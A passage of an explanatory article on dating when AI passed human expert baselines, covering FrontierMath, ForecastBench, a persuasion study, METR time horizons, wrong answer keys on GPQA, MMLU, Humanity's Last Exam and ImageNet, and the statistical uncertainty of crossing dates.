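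On hard problems, a group may be a more natural baseline than any individual. FrontierMath contains about 300 original mathematics problems, ranging from advanced undergraduate level to ones that challenge Fields Medal winners. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which about 40 people, a mix of exceptional undergraduates and specialists, worked in eight teams. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could search the internet and write code but not use AI.

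The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the best teams solved 26%, or six problems. Eight problems, or 35%, were solved by at least one of the eight teams. OpenAI's o4-mini solved five, which was more than the average team but one fewer than the best teams and three fewer than all the teams combined. Every problem that o4-mini solved was also solved by at least one team.

Neither the average nor the combined score is quite fair. Sixteen of the problems needed specialist knowledge of topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics or number theory, and no team had specialists in all four, so the average score understates what a well-chosen team could do. The combined score is too high for a fair comparison because people had eight attempts at each problem, while o4-mini had one. Epoch AI estimates human performance on these problems at 20% to 30%, a range that includes o4-mini's 22%.

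Models improve too when only their best attempt counts. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 averaged 29% on a single run over the main FrontierMath problems. With eight runs, it solved 43% at least once. All the models and runs that Epoch AI had collected solved 57% between them. Eight attempts instead of one multiplied GPT-5's score by about 1.5, compared with about 1.8 for eight human teams instead of one. The problems weren't the same, but it makes sense that the human teams would gain more, since different people know different things and repeated runs of a model draw on the same knowledge.

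Most of the 23 competition problems were research-level, so Epoch AI also estimated what people would score on the whole FrontierMath benchmark. It calculated the teams' scores at each difficulty level and weighted them by each level's share of the benchmark. This gave about 30% for the average team and 52% for the teams combined.

However, the same calculation gave o4-mini about 37%, when it had really scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI suspects that the easier problems in the competition were easier than usual. If the estimate is too high for people by the same proportion, their scores should be about 15% and 27% instead:

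| Baseline for the full benchmark | Score | When a model passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average team, scaled down | 15% | By April 2025 (o4-mini) |
| Eight teams combined, scaled down | 27% | By October 2025 (GPT-5) |
| Average team, Epoch AI's estimate | 30% | Between October 2025 and April 2026 |
| Eight teams combined, Epoch AI's estimate | 52% | Probably by June 2026 |

The last two dates are approximate. LLM Stats' *FrontierMath* lists a score of 47.6% for GPT-5.4, which was out by early April 2026. In June, Epoch AI replaced the original problems with a corrected set. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, reports that Claude Fable 5 solved about 88% of the hardest group in the new set, so it would presumably have beaten 52% on the easier groups. AI can be said to have passed mathematicians in April 2025 or more than a year later. Part of the difference comes from choosing between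 one team and eight, and much of the rest comes from converting their scores to the full benchmark.

### Forecasters, one at a time and as a crowd

Researchers have compared AI forecasts with those of both crowds of experts and individual experts. ForecastBench is a benchmark of questions about future events, such as whether a country's inflation will rise by a certain date. A forecaster gives each event a probability, *f*, and the outcome, *o*, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's Brier score is the average of (*f* − *o*)², so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

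In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts on 200 questions from the general public and from superforecasters, people who have consistently done well in forecasting tournaments. The two human baselines are the groups' median forecasts on each question. Both therefore represent a crowd, which usually does better than most of its members because individual errors partly cancel out.

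At first the best models only roughly matched the public. By about October 2025, several had overtaken it, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The public's median forecast had fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd within a year. The superforecasters were still ahead, scoring 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues estimated that models were improving by 0.016 a year and projected that they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

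Models likely matched superforecasters a little earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, combined several models with searches for recent news. It also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) dates that crossing to June 29. In August, Cassi's system scored 76.6 on these questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6, on an index where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

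According to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, superforecasters still ranked first on market and dataset questions together at about the time of the July announcement, with an index of 69.3. The time AI took to go from passing the public to passing superforecasters therefore depends on which questions count. It was probably between 9 and 20 months on market questions, but on both types together AI and the superforecasters were still statistically tied.

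This comparison uses little human data. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered the questions once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had been settled by August 2026. Cassi's system answered different questions, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it compares each forecaster with the market price. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.017 better than the market's, and Cassi's was 0.022 better, with wide and overlapping margins of error.

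This adjustment also changes the human score on the leaderboard without any new human forecasts. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions and the best AI 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' score had dropped to 75.6. Dominus attributes the drop to harder questions entering the pool, which lowered everyone's index. Cassi's August score of 76.6 is well below the superforecasters' April score, but the two can't be meaningfully compared because the scale had changed.

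The market price is another expert baseline, reflecting the judgment of everyone who bets. In April, the best AI scored about half a point below the market price on the day forecasts were due. By August, Cassi's system scored more than 4 points above it. AI apparently passed the market only shortly before it passed the superforecasters. Both had the advantage of seeing an earlier price before they answered, but most leaderboard entries did worse than they would have by copying that price.

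Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that AI was being compared with a human baseline from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that its extrapolation gets less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the institute's earlier results compared one model with the median of a crowd, and suggested comparing one model with one person, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

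A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus compared professional forecasters with AI bots, both as teams and as individuals. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. This is practically a tie (*p* = 0.935), down from a 20-point lead for the professionals in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The best bot beat the other six, so AI had passed the median professional but not the best.

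Picking the top four of ten after the event rewards luck, as it does on MMMU, so some of the four may not be better than the best bot in the long run. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote in November that AIs "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions, but Wilson's ranking supports only "equal", and only for teams. Alexander puts ordinary chatbots about six months behind the specialized systems, so the date when a general-purpose model passed the experts is later for any of these baselines.

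### Debaters who lost to AI at every level

Sometimes the choice between typical and outstanding experts hardly matters, because AI is well ahead of both. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared how far their opinions moved with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

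The human persuaders came from four groups, and one group took part twice:

| Human persuaders | Number of people | Average change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best laypeople from a tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
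| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The tournament started with 1,154 laypeople, so its winners were roughly the top tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win £1,000. For the coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their messages got longer and contained more facts, but their improvement of about one point could have been due to chance.

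Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive each person in the first two experiments was, and even the highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. They adjusted extreme results toward the group's average to allow for luck. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 that chance would have produced if people and AI had been equally persuasive.

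Accountants' results ranged from 0% to 90%, but true persuasiveness within a typical group seems to have varied much less, with a standard deviation of under one point. Replacing the typical debater with the best one therefore hardly raises the baseline. AI was ahead of all five groups by the time of the conversations, between about November 2025 and April 2026. The experiments don't show when it passed each group, because the published averages combine several models.

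The result depends on letting AI write faster and at greater length than people. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, though it would still have been about 5 points ahead of the random laypeople. The reference group therefore matters again under these limits, because AI had clearly passed ordinary people but only tied the best-prepared experts.

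AI also beat experts at getting people to act. In the fourth experiment, it competed with 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children, and volunteers could give the charity part of a £1 bonus. AI increased donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. After 5 to 10 months, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. These results come from text conversations between strangers, and salespeople or politicians might do better than debaters.

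### Experts' working time

METR's time horizons measure the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Human experts supply the working time for each task instead of a score to beat. Using faster experts shortens a model's measured horizon, much as a higher human score makes a benchmark harder to pass. If a task takes one expert two hours and a faster expert one hour, a model that can do it has matched only one hour of the faster expert's work.

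METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures human time on most tasks by hiring contractors with about five years of relevant experience and asking them to work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Leaving out failures probably makes the contractors look faster than they would if everyone had to finish. Because the contractors are new to the task, METR compares them with a new hire or a freelancer, and believes a professional who already knew the project would usually be faster.

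That difference can be large. METR's original 2025 paper found that people who maintained a codebase fixed problems in it several times faster than hired contractors. To see how this changes a crossing date, suppose that the time horizon is *H* today and doubles every *D* months. In contractors' time, it reaches a task length of *T* after

*D* × log₂(*T* / *H*) months.

If the people who know the code work *k* times as fast, each hour of their work takes a contractor *k* hours. To match *T* hours of their work, a model needs a time horizon of *kT* hours in contractors' time, which takes *D* × log₂(*kT* / *H*) months. Subtracting the first wait from the second leaves

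delay in the crossing date = *D* × log₂(*k*).

The delay doesn't depend on the length of the task or on how good models are today. A factor of 5 is about 2.3 doublings (log₂ 5), so the delay is about 16 months if the time horizon doubles every 7 months and about 9 months if it doubles every 4.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The delays, in months, are:

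| How much faster the experts are | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 times | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| 10 times | 21 | 14 | 10 |

The 131-day doubling time is probably the best guide to recent progress, since the 89-day one is based on a shorter period of data. The 95% interval for the 131-day estimate is 107 to 161 days, so a factor of 5 delays the date by 8 to 12 months.

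Comparing actual models gives a similar result. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 320 minutes, measured in contractors' time. For experts who are five times as fast, that is 64 minutes. This is close to the 60 minutes, in contractors' time, that METR estimated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out nine months earlier.

The choice can also push a crossing beyond what METR can measure. Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, was the first model in these estimates to pass an eight-hour working day. To match eight hours of work by people who are five times as fast, a model would need a time horizon of 40 hours. At 131 days per doubling, that would take another seven or eight months, until about September. But METR warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its human times for the longest tasks are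 also mostly estimates, because people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or more.

A factor of 5 may be too high for METR's own tasks. They are self-contained and come with full instructions, so knowing the project should help less than it does with a real codebase. The models also lack that knowledge. If a company gave a model its documentation and past discussions, the model might handle longer tasks, and the delay would be shorter than the formula predicts.

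## What happens to the expert baseline when some answer keys are wrong?

Most benchmarks give a point for matching the answer key, whether or not the key is right. When the key is wrong, an expert can lose a point for giving the right answer, and a model can gain one by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the question. These errors, which researchers call label noise, can affect human and model scores by different amounts, so they can make the crossing date too early or too late.

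### How wrong keys change a score

Suppose that a share *e* of the questions have a wrong answer in the key. A test taker gets a share *p* of the sound questions right and agrees with the key on a share *a* of the faulty ones. The score is then

score = (1 − *e*)*p* + *ea*

In a hypothetical test, 10% of the answer keys are wrong. An expert correctly answers 80% of the questions with correct keys and matches 25% of the wrong keys, as would be expected from guessing among four options. The expert's score is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 25% = 74.5%. A model that also correctly answers 80% of the questions with correct keys, but matches 60% of the wrong keys, scores 78%. It appears to have passed the expert, although it is no better on the questions with correct keys.

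The model could even be slightly worse than the expert and still tie. It scores 74.5% once it answers 76.1% of the sound questions correctly, so the wrong keys hide an expert lead of almost 4 points. If the model's score rises by 10 points a year, as scores did on MMLU, it seems to pass the expert about four months early. At the late-2024 pace on GPQA, 57 points a year, it seems to pass about three weeks early.

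How often an expert agrees with the key on a faulty question depends on the fault. If the right answer is among the options but the key marks a different one, an expert will almost never agree with the key and will do worse than someone guessing at random. If two options are equally defensible, the expert will pick the key's answer about half the time. If the question only has a misprint and its meaning is still clear, the expert will nearly always get the point. A test with 10% faulty questions can therefore lower an expert's score by anything from almost nothing to 10 points.

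Models may match wrong answers in the key more often than experts do. Many of these errors are common misconceptions, which appear many times in the models' training data. The benchmark itself may also be in that data, and a model that has memorized the key will reproduce its errors.

### The highest score that skill can earn

Someone who gets every sound question right and never agrees with a wrong key scores 1 − *e*, the score ceiling, which is 90% in the example. Any points above that come from agreeing with wrong keys. An expert who got every sound question right and agreed with a quarter of the wrong keys would score 92.5%. A model that also got every sound question right but agreed with 60% of the wrong keys would score 96%.

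David Rein, who led the work on GPQA, suggests estimating the ceiling from how often experts agree with the key. On the full GPQA collection, experts agreed with the key 74% of the time, not counting mistakes they admitted, so up to 26% of the questions may have been faulty. Rein argues that such a benchmark is still useful because, below 74%, a higher score means more knowledge or better reasoning, as long as models learn to answer the sound questions before matching the faulty ones. Improvements beyond 74% increasingly come from predicting question writers' mistakes.

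An expert can match the answer key even on a flawed question, because many of the mistakes are systematic. For example, one GPQA question about quantum computing misused a technical term and contained a wrong formula, but a physicist could still work out which answer the writer had in mind.

The 74% ceiling doesn't apply to GPQA Diamond. Under its selection rules, a question with a wrong key could be included only if at least one expert validator agreed with the key for a bad reason. Rein thinks this was rare but had no data on it, and estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond's questions are sound.

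The formula allows a rough estimate. If 26% of the full collection was faulty and validators agreed with a quarter of the wrong keys, they must have got about 79% of the sound questions right, since they agreed with the key on 65% of all questions. Two validators would then both agree with the key on 62% of the sound questions (0.79²) but on only 6% of the faulty ones (0.25²), so about 3% of the questions that passed this test would be faulty. If validators agreed with half of the wrong keys, the figure would be 15%. Both figures may be somewhat low, because the makers also removed questions that most non-experts could answer, and those were probably sound.

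Later model scores suggest that Rein's guess was about right. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% would be very hard to explain if 26% of Diamond's questions were faulty, because even with every sound question right, the model would have had to match 86% of the wrong keys. If it matched none of the wrong keys, at most 3.7% of the questions can be faulty. If it matched 60% of them, at most about 9% can be. This isn't proof, since GPQA has been online since 2023 and models may have memorized some of the answers.

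The scores also don't show whether the last few mistakes are errors by the models or errors in the answer key. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was marked wrong on only nine of the 198 questions, and a handful of errors in the key could account for most of them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", and in September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index for the same reason.

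Wrong answer keys barely affect the crossing dates on GPQA, however. If 3% of Diamond's keys are wrong, a model that agrees with 60% of them gains only about one point on an expert who agrees with 25%. In late 2024, one point was about a week of progress. Even that probably didn't change the crossing date, since the record jumped by 18 points on the day OpenAI announced o1.

### MMLU-Redux

Scores on MMLU rose more slowly, so errors in its answer key matter more. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues published MMLU-Redux, for which they rechecked 5,700 questions by hand, 100 from each of the 57 subjects. They looked for wrong keys, questions with no right answer or several, and unclear wording. They estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. The error rate varies widely by subject, and in virology they found problems with 57% of the questions they checked.

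An error rate of 6.5% puts the ceiling at 93.5%, above the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts. But that estimate is based partly on real exam results, which MMLU's faulty key didn't affect. It is therefore closer to *p*, the share of sound questions that an expert gets right, than to the score an expert would get on MMLU.

An expert who got 89.8% of the questions with correct answer keys right and matched the wrong key on a quarter of the others would score 85.6% on MMLU. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, so against this adjusted baseline it passed the experts nine months before Gemini Ultra's disputed 90.0% and 18 months before OpenAI's o1 models exceeded 90% with a single answer per question.

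This result is fragile because experts would outscore GPT-4 if they agreed with more than about 37% of the wrong keys. That could easily happen, since Gema and colleagues also counted unclear questions as errors, and an expert can often guess what those questions mean.

GPT-4 may also have gained points by matching wrong keys. If it matched 60% of them, its overall score of 86.4% implies that it got about 88.2% of the sound questions right, still below the expert baseline of 89.8%. A fairer test would give people and models only the questions that passed the recheck.

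### Humanity's Last Exam

The makers of Humanity's Last Exam wanted questions that AI couldn't answer, and the way they selected them probably raised the share of wrong answer keys. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI explain that contributors had to test each question on several leading models before submitting it. All the models had to get an exact-answer question wrong, and all but one had to get a multiple-choice question wrong. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

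A screening test that keeps only the questions models fail will also keep a question that a model answers correctly if the key is wrong, because the correct answer is marked as a failure. Suppose 5% of the written questions have a wrong key, and the models' answers match the key on 80% of the sound questions and 10% of the faulty ones. The test then keeps 20% of the sound questions and 90% of the faulty ones, which raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to about 19%.

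The human reviewers could catch some of these errors, but the makers didn't expect them to check every solution in full. Instead, the makers invited the public to report errors after the release.

The makers also ran two audits before the release, each on 200 questions. Students from top American universities worked through the questions in full, then discussed every suspected error with the organizers and the question writers until all agreed. The first audit revealed typical problems, such as answers that depended on rounding. The makers removed or revised similar questions before running the second audit on a new sample. They estimate that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of the public questions. With a sample of 200, sampling error alone could put this estimate off by about 5 percentage points in either direction.

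FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientists, reached a much higher figure for biology and chemistry. It used human reviewers and AI to compare the answers in those subjects with published research, and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The makers responded with a review of their own, covering biology, chemistry and health. The result depended on how many experts had to object:

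| Who checked | Questions covered | Share judged faulty | Score ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The makers, second audit | Whole exam | 15.4% | 85% |
| The makers, several reviewers per question | Biology, chemistry and health | about 18% | 82% |
| The makers, counting any single objection | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% | 75% |
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | about 29% | 71% |

The makers argue that a single reviewer isn't enough, because in several cases one reviewer knew a decisive fact, such as a finding in a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. This is a good reason to use several reviewers, but it also means that a lone objector may be right.

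They also point out that some answers come from the contributors' own experiments, so outsiders can't find them in the literature. Such an answer may well be correct, but others can't easily confirm it. Their third argument is that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for an answer that would hold without the options. This argument seems fair, since test takers can see the options.

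The disagreement matters less for the whole exam than it appears to in the table. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up only 18% of the questions. If 29% of those questions are faulty rather than 18%, the error rate for the whole exam rises by about 2 points. Scores on the exam rose by roughly 30 points in a year, so a 2-point difference would move a crossing date by less than a month.

The makers have since released a refined version called HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Scores on the two versions aren't interchangeable, even if the questions are equally difficult. A model that gets 60% of the sound questions right and never matches a wrong key scores 51% on an exam with 15.4% faulty questions and 60% on one with none. Someone who compared both scores with the same human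 baseline would mistake the 9-point difference for about four months of progress.

### FrontierMath

When Epoch AI had a random sample of FrontierMath problems reviewed a second time, about 1 in 20 needed correction. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems but assumed 10% had them, to be safe.

In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. Epoch AI released a new version in June after human review. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original set.

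This changes how to interpret an earlier estimate. By October 2025, existing models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch AI estimated that further runs would not raise that share above 70%. It attributed 10 of the remaining 30 percentage points to errors and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time.

But if a third of the problems had fatal errors, the highest score a model could expect was about 67%. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a model would almost never match a wrong key by luck. Many of the problems that seemed too hard for AI may have had wrong answer keys.

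The errors also affect the human baseline. Epoch AI estimated the combined score of the eight MIT teams at 52% on the original benchmark. Assuming the problems they attempted had errors at the same rate as the rest, this is equivalent to about 78% of the sound problems if a third were faulty, or about 90% if all of the 42% that were corrected had wrong answers. Some of those corrections may have been less serious. Claude Fable 5 reportedly scored 88% on the hardest corrected problems, which is between these two figures. It presumably did better on the easier ones, so it had probably passed the combined teams by June 2026 in either case, but by much less than the 52% baseline suggests.

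### ImageNet in 2015 and in 2020

One of the most famous claims that AI had passed humans involved ImageNet, a collection of photographs that programs sort into 1,000 categories. In its annual contest, a program could make five guesses per photograph and was marked right if any matched the label. Andrej Karpathy, then a PhD student at Stanford, practiced on 500 photographs and then labeled 1,500 others with an error rate of 5.1%. In February 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% and announced that their program had surpassed human-level performance.

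Each photograph has only one official label, even if it shows a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a cup of coffee. Allowing five guesses mostly solves this problem. Karpathy and colleagues found that about 5 of the 1,500 photographs, or 0.3%, had labels that were plainly wrong. The program's lead over Karpathy was smaller, at 0.16 points. If the program had matched half of the wrong labels and Karpathy none, that would account for almost the entire lead, but nobody has shown that this happened.

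After the contest, researchers mostly reported accuracy with a single guess, which depends much more on the labels being correct. Two groups re-examined the labels in 2020.

Lucas Beyer and colleagues relabeled ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They collected possible labels from several image models and asked people which ones applied, so a photograph could have several correct labels or none. The original labels agreed with the new ones for only about 90% of the photographs, and the best models of 2020 agreed with the new ones slightly more often. Recent models had improved less on the new labels than on the old ones. This suggests that some of their progress came from learning the original labelers' habits, which raised their *a* in the formula.

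Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues also tested people. Over a year, trained labelers assigned all the appropriate labels to 40,000 photographs, and five people then took the full 1,000-category test. Only the latest models, from 2020, were as accurate as the best of the five. On the 590 categories of objects, people were still about 4 points ahead. The other categories include more than a hundred dog breeds, which few people can tell apart.

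The program by He and colleagues beat Karpathy's score in 2015 under the contest's rules, and the new labels don't change that. With corrected labels, a single guess and the best of five trained people as the baseline, the crossing would be in 2020, and later still for objects alone. The five-year difference can't all be attributed to the corrected labels, because the number of guesses and the people changed too. AI Impacts' comparison of trained and untrained people on ImageNet found a 3-year gap, which suggests that the choice of people could account for a large part of the difference.

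### Too early, too late or never

The same faulty key can make the crossing date earlier or later, depending on where the human score comes from. In the invented example, the model scores 78% on the day it becomes as good as the expert, who gets 80% of the sound questions right. Its score rises by 10 points a year.

If the expert takes the same test, the baseline is 74.5%, and the model passes it four months too early. If the 80% comes from a different exam with a correct key, the model must gain another 2 points after matching the expert, so it passes the baseline more than two months too late. If the best expert gets 97% on that other exam, the model never passes, because it can score only 96% even if it gets every question with a correct key right.

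MMLU's virology questions come close to this last case. If 57% of them are faulty, a model that answers every sound question correctly still needs to agree with about 82% of the wrong keys to reach a baseline of 90%. The same is true of a virologist, so no expert could reach that baseline on this test by skill alone.

Humanity's Last Exam has no standard human score, so anyone who wants an expert baseline has to assume one. If the makers' error rate of 15.4% is right, a model that answered every sound question correctly would score about 85%, because about three-quarters of the questions require an exact answer, which makes it hard to match a wrong key by luck. The model would appear to be 5 points short of the experts if their score were assumed to be 90%, which may sound modest for a team of specialists who each answer questions in their own field.

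## How precisely can a crossing be dated?

A crossing date is less exact than a model's announcement date makes it look, because the human baseline is much less exact. Wei and colleagues checked 115 baselines against a checklist they based on psychology, economics and political science, fields with long experience of comparing groups of people. The lay summary of *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* concludes that most comparisons between AI and people "aren't very trustworthy". Many studies test too few people, and others in effect give people and models different tasks. Romero and colleagues, who cite the review, add that human scores often come without any estimate of their uncertainty.

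Testing too few people can move the crossing date in either direction, but giving people and models different tasks can move it a long way in one direction. When Kang and colleagues gave people a benchmark's original two to five answer options instead of two, people's accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. A tester who let people choose between two answers but gave models the full list would therefore set the human baseline far too high. If model scores rose by 10 points a year, as they did on MMLU, the crossing would appear about a year and a half to two years late.

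A separate checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, asks AI developers to report such differences between the human test and the AI test, along with the participants' qualifications and the resources they could use. Developers who summarize the human scores differently from the model's, for example by comparing the best person with the model's average, have to justify the choice.

### From points to weeks

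Even a careful test has some random error, because a different set of equally hard questions would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a test that marks each answer right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

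The PhD holders OpenAI recruited for GPQA Diamond scored 69.7% on its 198 questions. The standard error is √(0.697 × 0.303 / 198), or about 3.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from 63% to 76%.

Dividing by the pace of progress turns this into an error in time, just as it did for the gap between two baselines:

error in the crossing date ≈ error in the baseline / points gained per year

In late 2024 the record on GPQA Diamond was rising by about 57 points a year, so 3.3 points corresponds to about three weeks. The 95% interval extends about six weeks in either direction.

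The crossing date is more certain here than the formula suggests. On the day OpenAI announced o1, the record score jumped from below the 95% interval to above it, so any baseline within the interval gives the same date. If only released models count, a baseline in the top 3 points of the interval would move the date to December, because o1-preview scored only 73.3%.

The model's score has a standard error too. If the two errors are *a* and *b*, the error in the gap between model and human is

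√(*a*² + *b*² − 2*abr*)

where *r* is the correlation between their results from question to question. At the crossing, both scores are near 70% and both errors are about 3.3 points. If people and the model find completely unrelated questions hard, *r* is 0 and the error in the gap is 4.6 points, or about four weeks. If *r* is 0.5, it is 3.3 points again, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores together. This is a good reason to give people and models the same questions. Calculating *r* takes the human results for each question, so a published average isn't enough.

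The simple formula can also understate uncertainty. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the links between questions, compared with 0.44 without. The formula can fail on very short tests. Someone who answers all 20 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, even though 20 questions cannot prove perfect ability. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this kind of error bar for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies treating an average as if it followed a bell curve. For a score of 69.7% on 198 questions, however, a method better suited to small samples moves the ends of the interval by less than half a point.

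### Different people, different scores

None of this accounts for which people happened to take the test. If people's abilities have a standard deviation of σ, the average of *k* people has an additional standard error of about σ / √*k*.

Suppose OpenAI tested ten PhD holders (its announcement gave no number), and their abilities had a standard deviation of 15 points. The choice of people would then add an error of 4.7 points, more than the 3.3 points from the questions. The two errors combine to about 5.8 points (√(3.3² + 4.7²)). For the 12 accountants, whose scores ranged from 0% to about 90%, the error from the choice of people alone could be as large as 8 points.

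On a slow benchmark, errors of this size matter much more:

| Scores and period | Points gained per year | Date error from 3.3 points (questions only) | Date error from 5.8 points (questions and ten people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, late 2024 | 57 | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, over one year | about 30 | 6 weeks | 10 weeks |
| MMLU, 2020 to 2024 | about 10 | 4 months | 7 months |
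| Stanford HAI's MMMU scores, winter 2025–26 | about 3 | 14 months | 25 months |

These are single standard errors, so a 95% interval would extend about twice as far in each direction. The table applies GPQA's errors to every benchmark to isolate the effect of speed. The real errors differ, and MMLU's is smaller because it has thousands of questions.

Testing more people reduces only the random error in a human baseline. The ARC-AGI-1 study had 1,729 participants, but its average was uncertain by 13 points because some of them dropped out. Another thousand participants with the same dropout rate would not have reduced that uncertainty.

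### How firm is the record?

Repeating a test makes a model's score more reliable, but it can't remove all the uncertainty. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, and the standard errors for eight leading models were still 2 to 3.2 points. Repeats average out a model's inconsistency, but they don't measure how it would do on other questions.

In METR's time horizons, measuring the model adds more uncertainty than measuring the human baseline. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. The central estimate is longer than an eight-hour working day, but the low end is shorter.

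The frontier record is also biased upward because it keeps only the highest score. If 100 people answered 198 true-or-false questions by flipping a coin, the best of them would typically score about 59%, even though none of them knew any of the answers. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) distinguishes the best score in a group from the true performance of its best member.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this bias, known as the winner's curse, on several AI leaderboards. One was SWE-bench Verified, on which 173 entries had tried to fix 500 software problems. They estimated the bias in four steps:

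1. Draw 268 of the problems at random, allowing repeats, and rank the models on that sample.
2. Compare the winner's score on the sample with its score on all 500 problems.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Scale the result down, because a sample of 268 is noisier than the full set.

The two models tied for first on this benchmark scored 79.2%, and the estimated bias in that top score was 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than this bias. Across 14 benchmarks, the bias in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

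To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked the leaders using half the problems and rescored them on the other half. The leaders' original scores were off by an average of 2.38 points, and the correction reduced this to 0.73.

An inflated record crosses a baseline too early. If scores rise 10 points a year, an inflation of 0.9 points moves the crossing about five weeks earlier, and 3.86 points moves it more than four months earlier. The bias is largest when many models have similar scores near the top. It would have been small for o1, which beat the previous GPQA record by 18 points, because ordinary luck could not have put an older model ahead of it.

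### What happens between releases

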